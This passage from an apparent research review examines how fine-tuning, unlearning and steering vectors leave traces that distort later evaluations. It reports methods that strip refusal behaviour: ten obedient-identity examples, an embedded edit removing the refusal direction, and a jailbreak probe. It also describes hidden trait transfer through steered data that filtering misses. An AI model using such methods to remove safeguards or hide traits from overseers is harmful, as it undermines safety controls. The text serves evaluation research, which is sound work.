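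Practice may explain much of this benefit. The copies that controlled their rewards gave the rewarded sequence in almost every round, while their partners gave it in about 15% of rounds. Schulz also trained other copies to imitate the first group's answers without the rewards. These imitators gained 3.35 points over the untrained reference, compared with 3.81 for the copies they imitated.

A second experiment removed this difference by giving both copies in each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards followed the answers then learned a different three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points. They also started 2.92 points higher, which may explain some of the gap, because a higher starting probability can change how fast it rises.

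To locate the difference in the first experiment, Schulz built a linear model of each copy from its starting answers and its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect those answers. This model predicted the advantage before the new training began. Giving both copies in a pair the same Jacobian almost eliminated the predicted advantage, and swapping their Jacobians reversed it. The residue was therefore a difference in how the copies responded to training. An ordinary evaluation does not measure this, but a short trial run of the next fine-tune would.

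### Testing the evidence against an unrelated intervention

The faster relearning in the three-stage results matters when a sequence of interventions returns to similar data, for example when a team tries several versions of one dataset on the same working copy. It does not show that what an earlier fine-tune leaves behind biases an unrelated later intervention. If intervention A teaches refusal and B teaches chemistry, the results are little help in predicting B's score.

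Evidence on unrelated training comes mainly from Lu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues. In both studies, the residue of earlier training changed which skills the later training damaged, and the damaged skill was related to the data that set the copies apart. The later training could still have the same intended effect across copies. In the reinforcement learning test, the web-text and safety-text copies reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on one arithmetic task and 40.0% and 39.8% on another. An evaluator who measured only arithmetic would have missed the large carryover in the side effect on refusal.

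The game experiment is an exception because the models' speed of learning the new task changed. But the new tasks were short symbol games, and all the pairs came from small models with only some of their weights trained. It is too early to expect the same in a commercial model that moves from coding to medical data.

*The Viscosity of Logic* reports hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the path as well as the final setting. Its evidence is weaker than that of the other studies, partly because one path trained for twice as long.

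The statistical evidence is also weak. With five seeds, a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.032 for logic and 0.021 for following output formats, while the difference in sycophancy was not significant. A simple correction for testing three abilities would raise both p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05. A rank-based test gave 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs. Each ability score is based on only two to four test items, and at nearby settings the logic score changed sign between seeds. On its own, the study is not good evidence of carryover.

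The findings on emergent misalignment need some caution too. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* also found that a few good examples seemed to erase the misbehaviour almost at once. But when the experimenters normalised surface properties of the training data and kept its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Some of the speed of change in such experiments may therefore come from the format of the data. The safety and sentiment results of Huang and colleagues don't depend on emergent misalignment, and internal measurements are consistent with them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)*, retraining on health data weakened an internal "toxic persona" feature but did not return it to baseline.

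More training of the same kind does not necessarily remove the traces. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* studied pairs of small image classifiers in which the two networks had learned the same two tasks in opposite orders. In the main experiment, 16 of 20 pairs reached matching accuracy, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on about 3% of images. In a longer run, the internal difference between the networks had not shrunk after 50,000 shared updates. Comparing two language models answer by answer may likewise reveal differences that their total scores hide.

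### Elasticity and spurious forgetting

Two other explanations compete with the one that Huang and colleagues offer, and they make different predictions about what a later evaluation will find.

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Their theorem is that when a model is fine-tuned on a small new dataset, compression worsens on each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly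 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

Elasticity predicts that deeper alignment will reverse faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection (2026)* describes the expected pattern, in which models trained on a larger amount of aligned data perform better at first but deteriorate faster under harmful fine-tuning, and larger models show a steeper initial drop. A harmful fine-tune B would then do more damage if the safety fine-tune A before it had been more thorough.

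The theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets jointly, and it has no term for their order, so it can't explain why the same billion tokens protected refusal in only one order. A pull towards pretraining also doesn't explain why a model that has returned to its baseline score still assigns higher probability to its old training data, or why this increase is larger after longer training.

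Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model often keeps knowledge it seems to have lost. In their account, performance depends on both the knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. A new fine-tune can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge in place.

One experiment used invented biographies to test whether a model loses old facts when it is trained on new ones. The model read facts about 100,000 people, learned to answer questions about them, and then learned about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining came at the end of the new task. The model must have kept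 most of the facts, because the retraining did not include the questions used to test it.

Llama 2 also lost and regained its safety behaviour after little training. Ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and ten refusals raised the score to about 99%. In a benchmark of eight successive tasks, accuracy on an old task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on a different one. In a series of evaluations, both this rebound and relearning after an unlearning pass would look like new learning.

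| Explanation | What an earlier fine-tune leaves | Prediction for later training | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | A weak change on top of pretraining | Quick return to pretrained behaviour, quicker after deeper alignment | The effect of order when the data are the same |
| Spurious forgetting | Knowledge that the model no longer applies | Quick recovery, even on items outside the retraining data | Different responses from copies that had not lost any performance |
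| Altered mix of answers (Huang and colleagues) | Different answers behind the same score | Faster relearning of the same data after longer first training | Effects under preference training and reinforcement learning, which its theory does not cover |

These explanations can all be partly right. An experiment could separate them by training copies of the model for different lengths of time, reversing that training until the copies score the same, and then training each copy on either its old data or unrelated data. If the copies differed only when retrained on their old data, evaluators could worry less about sequences of unrelated fine-tunes.

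How carryover changes in larger models is also unsettled. Elasticity predicts a stronger rebound as models and their pretraining data grow. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed amount of late training leaves a weaker imprint when more pretraining comes before it. Their models had about a billion parameters, and the largest in the three-stage experiment had eight billion, so neither study shows which effect would be stronger in a frontier model.

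## What an unlearning pass leaves behind

An unlearning pass can make a later fine-tune look better or worse than it is. The pass may suppress knowledge that the fine-tune then releases, and an evaluator may credit the fine-tune with adding it. The pass may also damage knowledge that the model should have kept, and an evaluator may blame the fine-tune for the loss. Both effects appear repeatedly in open models with up to 14 billion parameters, though mostly on benchmarks rather than real deletion requests.

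### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent, the simplest family, reverses the training objective so that each step makes the forget set less probable. The reversed objective has no natural stopping point, so a long run can ruin the model's other abilities. The added term that protects the retain set either trains the model on that set or keeps its predictions there close to the original ones.

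Preference-based methods weaken the push as forgetting proceeds. The best known is negative preference optimisation (NPO). If r is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting, the NPO loss for that answer is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely. A later version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model.

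Representation-based methods act on activations instead of output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, trains the model until text from the forget set produces activations close to a random target.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge from the weights or only to keep it out of the answers. It classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression, but describes growing evidence that the methods meant to remove knowledge mostly suppress it too. An evaluator planning a further fine-tune should therefore not rely on a method's stated aim to judge whether the knowledge is gone.

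### The score of a model that never held the data

Unlearning ideally produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, but even the retrained model does not necessarily score zero on that set. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found this in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on all of it and then tried to remove 400 of the pairs. The table shows how much of each reference answer the models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

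| Model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 |

The retrained model scores 0.381 because the questions supply much of the wording. When the team asked which book best reflected the work of an author's father, a radiologist, the retrained model answered in the right form but made up the title. A score of 0.381 on this test is therefore what to expect from a model that does not know the facts. After gradient ascent, the model scored far lower and could no longer answer anything.

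If a later fine-tune raised the gradient-ascent model's score from 0.000 to 0.38, it might only have repaired the model's general ability to answer questions without recovering any of the forgotten facts, because a model that had never seen those facts also scores 0.38.

### Recovery from harmless data

Researchers already knew by 2024 that a model can relearn forgotten content when fine-tuned on the forget set. Because those data contain the answers, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge or taught it again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore fine-tuned on data that do not contain the forgotten content, and called the resulting recovery benign relearning.

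In an experiment on TOFU, researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every question that mentioned one chosen book by each. When the unlearning had been light, the relearned model produced the missing titles in more than 70% of tests. For one author, the original model named the book "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", and the relearned model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. The model could hardly have guessed that title from the other questions, so it must have kept the title in its weights. Recovery became harder with deeper unlearning, and the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

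The team found a similar effect with copyrighted text. They trained Llama 2 to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then made it unlearn the excerpt. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, made its completions noticeably closer to the original wording.

A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests a mechanism. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, had it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the name never appeared in the new data. After 17 steps, it produced "Mark" on every test prompt if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, on 23% of prompts if they had contained it three times, and on none if they had contained it once. Unlearning had made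 each name less likely but left the association between them, so restoring one name also restored the other.

Relearning on data with almost no connection to the lists had a smaller effect. The pair appeared for 9% of prompts after relearning on gibberish and for 20% after relearning on women's names, up from none before.

These results suggested that recovery depends on how closely the new data match the forgotten topic, and a later benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that benchmark. Its datasets differed in size, and its designers trained on each one for a full pass, so the model received more updates from the larger datasets. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared.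 For Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

They then tested whether sentence form mattered more than topic. From TOFU they chose the questions that asked for an author's full name, unlearned them along with the rest of the forget set, and compared two kinds of later fine-tuning data:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born
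- full-name questions about different authors

The second kind was about twice as similar to the forgotten questions, measured by character edits, and restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on full-name questions about other people brought names back, while many updates on other questions about the people whose names were forgotten did not. In the team's example, the answers to those other questions contain the person's full name, so training on the form of the question helped more than training on text that included the name.

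This fits the account by Zheng and colleagues, in which a model keeps facts but loses the ability to apply them to a task. It also means that an evaluator can't rule out recovery by checking that the next fine-tune covers a different subject, because a set of chemistry questions may share its format with a forget set about business. Yoon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business material. They also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made benign relearning much weaker, so evaluators should find out whether the unlearning data were varied or followed one template.

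### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes of unlearning by comparing the original model, the unlearned model and a briefly relearned one. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance collapses on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if performance on the retain set holds. It is reversible if relearning brings the forget-set score almost back to its original value, and irreversible if a large drop remains.

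| Regime | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Only the forget-set score falls | Forget-set score returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Both scores collapse | Forget-set score returns |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Both scores collapse | Forget-set score stays low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Only the forget-set score falls | Forget-set score stays low |

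The last regime is the goal of unlearning. The single pass on Yi-6B described earlier belongs to the first regime. To produce the two catastrophic regimes, the team applied gradient ascent to the same model for 100 consecutive requests, using scientific abstracts and computer code, and then fine-tuned it once on everything it had unlearned. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent after unlearning and then after relearning.

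| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 12.3 → 39.9 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 39.9 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The maths column is the most informative because a brief fine-tune on abstracts and code is very unlikely to teach school maths from nothing. The ability must have survived in the weights while the model scored zero. An evaluator who tested only before and after the fine-tune would have credited the fine-tune with a 40-point gain in maths. The results on the forgotten abstracts are harder to interpret, since relearning on the forget set could have taught them afresh, and Xu and colleagues report no comparison with a model that had never trained on them.

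Scores after unlearning don't clearly show whether the forgetting is reversible. A drop to 9.1% accuracy on the forget set was fully reversible and a drop to 0.0% was permanent, but in a separate run a model at 0.0% recovered completely. The team tried to recover that model's knowledge without retraining it, using rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples and compression to four bits, but none of these raised accuracy above 0.03%. Questioning an unlearned model is therefore a poor test of what a later fine-tune might restore.

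Internal measurements did better. Xu and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, measured how far the average had moved, and averaged that distance over layers. After unlearning, the distance was about 12 at the middle learning rate and 133 at the highest, where recovery failed. These distances are not comparable between models, so an evaluator would have to calibrate the measure on each one. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a distance of only 1.8 when its forget-set accuracy was 0.1%, while Qwen3-14B had a distance of 26 and still scored 75.2%.

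How much knowledge returns also depends on the relearning data. In the run that recovered from 0.0%, the team varied the source and amount of this data. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, and the amounts are relative to the size of that set.

| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
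| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The forgetting looks permanent after a small unrelated fine-tune, but most of the score returns when the fine-tune uses ten times as much unrelated data. Any claim that forgetting is irreversible therefore applies only to a particular kind and amount of retraining, and a larger fine-tune later in the sequence may still bring the knowledge back. Some of the recovery is probably in general language ability, since the model had collapsed completely.

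Relearning can also restore knowledge removed by methods outside the gradient-ascent family. In a similar series of requests with RMU, forget-set accuracy fell to 22.1% and returned to 78.5% after relearning. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten items. Within 32 steps, a SimNPO model had regained 53% of the probability it had lost on the forgotten answers, while an NPO model barely changed. They also tested an extra training term that pushes the activations for forgotten text away from those for retained text. The term slowed the SimNPO model's recovery, but by 64 steps the models with and without it had recovered about equally.

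Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of the ideal regime, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The case is weaker than these figures suggest because the relearning data contained nothing from the forget set, and a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in the team's main experiments. Retain-set accuracy had also dropped by 14 points, a large loss for forgetting classed as non-catastrophic.

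### Damage from repeated passes

Tang and Khanna measured the effect of four successive deletion requests on a model trained on news articles from MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. They defined retained knowledge as how closely the model's answers about the articles it should remember match the reference answers.

| After request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO: retained knowledge | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
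| SimNPO: forgetting score | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| With the extra term: retained knowledge | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| With the extra term: forgetting score | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

With plain SimNPO, retained knowledge fell by 37% between the first request and the fourth. The extra term almost prevented this loss, but forgetting weakened with each request. A lower setting of the term did worse than either, and retained knowledge had dropped to 0.103 by the third request.

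The largest loss of retained knowledge came with the fourth request, but the experiment can't show why. The three earlier passes may have left the model fragile, or the fourth batch of articles may have been harder to remove cleanly. Applying only the fourth request to a fresh copy of the original model would distinguish these explanations. The experiment also tested only one sequence of requests.

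In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent unlearning to Llama 3 8B. A single removal request had little effect, but within 25 sequential requests accuracy had collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. They attribute part of the collapse to the many ordinary words that different requests share. Each pass lowers the probability of those words again, until the model can barely use them.

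They also ran sequences of up to 300 unlearning requests on invented texts that were personal, copyrighted or harmful (such as rumours). They scored retained knowledge on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a model that never saw the forget set. With gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B scored zero by the first measurement, at 60 requests. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.68 after 60 requests, 0.27 after 120 and zero after 180.

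General benchmarks can miss much of this damage. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama 3 8B scored only 0.09 on retained knowledge but still answered 58% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 66% for the model that never saw the forget set. An evaluator who checked only MMLU before the next fine-tune would find a moderately weakened model and might blame the fine-tune for later failures on the retained material.

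A long series of requests does not have to cause this damage. The method in *FIT to Forget* skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. After 300 requests, the model scored 0.71 on retained knowledge and kept nearly all of its MMLU score. Using the same algorithm for every request lowered the retained-knowledge score to 0.07.

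Two forgetting scores can also give a damaged model opposite results. Tang and Khanna measure how far a model has moved from the original towards one retrained without the data, and they cap the result at 1. The score in *FIT to Forget* measures closeness to the retrained model, so it falls if a model overshoots. In the TOFU figures above, gradient ascent scored 0.000, the retrained model 0.381 and the original 0.908. Gradient ascent therefore moved 0.908/0.527 = 1.72 times the required distance, which Tang and Khanna's cap reduces to a perfect 1. The *FIT to Forget* formula gives it 1 − |0/0.381 − 1| = 0. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that nonsense can score highly on their measure, so their perfect result after the fourth request may partly reflect damage rather than clean removal.

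### Who gets the credit and the blame

Suppose a team takes a model that has unlearned some facts unrelated to chemistry and fine-tunes it on chemistry questions. To find out what this fine-tune, B, does, the team also applies it to a copy of the model that never held those facts. A third run replaces B with a sham fine-tune that uses the same number of steps and the same settings, but data unrelated to chemistry or the removed facts. All figures are invented percentages of correct answers.

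| Model and training | Removed facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Never held the facts, then B | 20 → 22 | 70 → 68 |
| Unlearned, then B | 20 → 55 | 52 → 60 |
| Unlearned, then sham | 20 → 48 | 52 → 59 |

If the team tests only the unlearned model before and after B, it will attribute to B a gain of 35 points on the removed facts and 8 on the retained ones. If it compares the final model with the original baseline of 70 on retained facts, it will attribute a 10-point loss to B. The first row shows that in a model that was never unlearned, B raises the score on the first set of facts by 2 points and lowers the score on the second by 2. The other 33 points gained on the removed facts are knowledge that unlearning had suppressed and B made accessible again, and the 8-point gain on retained facts recovers part of the 18 points lost in unlearning.

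The sham shows how much of this almost any further training would have caused, which here is 28 of the 35 points on removed facts. B's teaching accounts for about 2 more, if the effects add up. The remaining 5 suggest that B restores removed knowledge more effectively than the sham does, perhaps because its questions resemble the forgotten ones in form. A second sham with B's question format but different content could test this. If the team uses only a plain-prose sham, it may wrongly conclude that the chemistry content is responsible.

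According to Yoon and colleagues, fine-tuning a properly retrained model on benign data should not bring back the forgotten content. The first row relies on this principle. If the score rises in that model too, the model is learning the content from the data, or the data make it easy to guess.

The comparison is harder to interpret when unlearning has overshot and damaged the model's ability to form answers. A model that starts at 0% on the removed facts may rise to 20% just because it can answer again. To measure this repair, the team can apply the same unlearning pass to the copy that never held the facts and then fine-tune it with B. That copy has no knowledge of the facts to recover, so any gain beyond what B teaches is likely to be repair. But the pass may damage the two copies differently, because it has less knowledge to suppress in a model that never learned the facts.

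If a developer plans to release the model after unlearning and fine-tuning, 55% is the right figure for the removed facts, because users will be able to get those facts from the model. The developer should still attribute the recovered facts to incomplete unlearning, not to the chemistry data.

When the facts to be unlearned are invented, it is easy to make a copy of the model that was never trained on them. *FIT to Forget* fine-tuned one copy of a model on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone. The second copy has less training data, so evaluators may want to add neutral text to give both copies the same number of training steps.

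For facts learned in pretraining, it is usually too expensive to train a comparison copy that never saw them. A practical substitute is to add invented facts to one copy of the model, unlearn them together with the real forget set, and check whether they return after the next fine-tune. A second copy that never received the invented facts serves as the control. This test can show that a fine-tune restores suppressed knowledge, but the amount restored may differ for the real facts. Most real facts appear many times in varied wording during pretraining, while the model learns the invented ones quickly from a few similar sentences.

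## What a steering vector leaves behind

A steering vector that acts only while the model runs changes no weights, so removing it restores the original model. It can still affect a later evaluation if the steered model's text stays in the conversation, if the software keeps attention states from that text, or if someone trains a model on that text. Embedded steering edits the weights, and nearly all of the edit can remain after the behaviour returns to its old level.

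### Computing and applying a vector

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, computed a vector for brevity from prompts that call for long answers, with and without an added instruction to give a very brief summary. At each layer they took

v = (mean activation with the instruction) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length 1. To steer at run time, a hook adds a multiple of d to the activation h at a chosen layer:

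h′ = h + c·d

The number c sets the steering strength, and a negative c suppresses the behaviour. The model recomputes its activations for every token, so removing the hook ends the direct effect. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) make the same point about the hook they used to steer a single neuron in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*.

A steering intervention is defined by its layer, tokens and strength as well as its vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares several choices of which tokens to steer and gives the highest strength used for each before the output broke down. On its Llama model, that strength was 80 when steering only the last prompt token and 3 when steering all tokens. Evaluators therefore need to record all four, or they can't confirm that two periods used the same intervention.

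### Text written under steering

Suppose an evaluator steers a model for three turns, then removes the steering hook and asks a fourth question in the same conversation. The three steered replies are still in the model's context when it generates the fourth.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show that brief steering can affect later parts of the same response. In one example, they steered only the last token of a harmful request, and the model began with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after reasoning. Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the effect persisted through altered internal states or through the words already written.

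Steering can affect later reasoning through the text alone, according to *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026). Its method guides the model's choice of tokens during only the first few reasoning steps, without editing activations. Later steps tended to stay safe after the guidance stopped.

However, the effect doesn't always last. *DIAL* (2026) reports ten-turn conversations in which every response stayed in the context. One version of its control method relies on a line of text before the response. From the second turn on, that line was missing, and the model stopped expressing the requested concept even though it could still imitate its first reply.

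Chawla and Dhiman's experiment is the closest to the evaluator's situation. They steered a chat character towards distance on some turns and warmth on others. Three model judges rated the replies as moving in the planned direction at 18 to 21 of the 24 planned switches, compared with 7 to 9 when the same schedule was applied to a random neuron. Earlier replies clearly did not lock the model into one style. But steering towards warmth can overcome leftover coldness that would still show if the steering simply stopped. Chawla and Dhiman also point out that later turns reflect the accumulated history as well as the vector.

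No one appears to have directly compared a model's unsteered reply after steered turns with its reply at the same point in a conversation that was never steered, which is the comparison that matters most here. Until someone does, evaluators should start a new conversation after removing a vector.

### Attention states computed under steering

Serving software caches an attention key and value for each token. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. If a steering hook was active when the model computed the cached keys and values, later tokens still use the steered versions after the hook is removed.

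An edit to a model's key-value cache can change its later behaviour. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited the stored keys and values once, at one position in the prompt, to encourage step-by-step reasoning. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell slightly on school maths problems. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes steering through the stored values alone, after edits to the keys had reduced coherence to 27%.

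*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured what ordinary steering unintentionally leaves in the cache. The vector shortened the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model and acted only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 answers written under steering through the model twice, once with the vector and once without, and compared the probability of every token. The probability of the token immediately after a steered break typically differed by a factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

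The other 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens per answer. A few such shifts could occasionally change a word and, with it, the rest of the answer, but they are tiny compared with the direct effect.

Vitenko's result suggests that steering affects later tokens mainly through the words already written, at least within a single answer. Vitenko's vector touched only a small share of tokens at one layer, so heavier steering may leave more in the cache. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) kept a standard vector on and the cache in place throughout 20-turn conversations. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. The text and the cache accumulated together, so that test can't separate their effects. Running the same transcript through a fresh process without steering would separate them,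 because it keeps the words but recomputes the attention states.

### Training on a steered model's output

Training a model on steered text moves the steering effect into the weights, so restarting the model doesn't remove it. Vitenko had Qwen3-8B solve 6,268 maths problems with the vector active, then fine-tuned an unsteered copy on the shortest correct solution to each. Without the vector, that copy used 33% fewer tokens than the original model on a mixed test and 29% fewer on hard problems. A control copy trained on the model's shortest unsteered solutions used only 0.2% and 2.1% fewer, so steering caused nearly all of the change. Each figure comes from one training run. Under preference training, steered data added little to what unsteered data achieved.

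Readers may not be able to see the trace that steering leaves in the data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, steered a model while it wrote sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the model on them. The copy's activations shifted in the same direction as the steered model's, even when the vector was random. The copy's behaviour changed only if the vector could also produce that behaviour at run time. Filtering the data for mentions of the trait would not have helped, because the numbers contained none.

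This kind of transfer works best when both copies start from the same model, which is always true when evaluators apply several interventions to one checkpoint. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, transfer was weaker and less consistent, and the hidden transfer of a trait disappeared. Transfer also depended on an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Fine-tuning and steering are related in the other direction too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* shows that the activation difference between a fine-tuned model and its base can serve as a steering vector.

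Another risk is leaving a steering hook on by accident during a fine-tune. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explores deliberate steering during training, which alters the hidden states and therefore the gradients that update the weights. A forgotten hook would do the same, and part of its effect could remain after the hook is removed. Nobody seems to have measured how large this accidental effect would be.

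### Writing a vector into the weights

Embedded steering applies the edit once, to the matrices that write into the stream of activations passed from layer to layer. Suppose a matrix W turns an internal signal z into a contribution h = Wz. The product dᵀh measures how far h points along the brevity direction d. To strengthen that part by a factor a, the model should produce

h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh) = (W + a·d dᵀW) z

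The expression in brackets does not depend on z, so an engineer can compute it in advance and store it in place of W:

W′ = W + a·d dᵀW

If a layer's contribution has 2 units along the brevity direction and a is 0.5, the edited layer writes 3 units. If the contribution has none, the edited layer still writes none, so this edit can only amplify something the model already does. A run-time vector adds the same amount whatever the layer contributes.

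Anyone who knows d and a can reverse the amplification, apart from rounding, by scaling the 3 back to 2. To remove a behaviour such as refusal, the sign changes and a is 1, giving W′ = W − d dᵀW. The edited layer then writes 0 along d whatever it wrote before, so the original values can be recovered only from a saved copy of the weights.

### Fine-tuning after embedded steering

Glass and colleagues embedded two edits, one at a time, in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed or weakened the refusal direction, and the other amplified brevity. They then trained every weight of each edited model with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals. The reinforcement learning used prompts from a dataset on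 helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

The refusal test used 100 harmful prompts, with another model as the judge. The brevity test measured answer length on 300 prompts that included a request to be brief.

| Model | Refusal (%), original → steered | After supervised | After reinforcement | Length (tokens), original → steered | After supervised | After reinforcement |
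|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 → 8 | 63 | 8 | 82.2 → 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 1 | 51 | 1 | 169.8 → 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 → 4 | 45 | 3 | 129.6 → 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 → 12 | 86 | 14 | 30.8 → 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 → 4 | 62 | 10 | 126.5 → 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 90 → 6 | 61 | 7 | 107.8 → 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

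Preservation is the share of the steering effect that remains after training:

P = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − steered)

For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, P = (96 − 51)/(96 − 1) = 0.47, so about half of the effect survived. The mean over the five models was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. For brevity, the mean was 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.03 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed as brief or became briefer, while Qwen3 lost most of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it.

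Glass and colleagues defined a vector recovery ratio to check whether training had undone the edit itself. The length ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix W writes along the steering direction d.

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the matrix writes along d as strongly as it originally did. The mean ratios were 1.02% for refusal and 0.04% for brevity after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.53% and 0.01% after reinforcement learning. The average of the four is 0.40%. In the condition where refusal lost 69% of its steering effect, only about 1% of the original strength along d had returned.

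Even that 1% overstates the reversal, because when an edit has removed d completely, any new writing along d raises ρ, whether or not it resembles what was there before. A stricter measure, the fraction of the edit that the training update cancelled, never exceeded 0.79% in 20 runs. Training changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but in the runs with complete removal, this change was nearly at right angles to the original pattern. The models must have recovered refusal in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

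### A baseline score with the edit still in place

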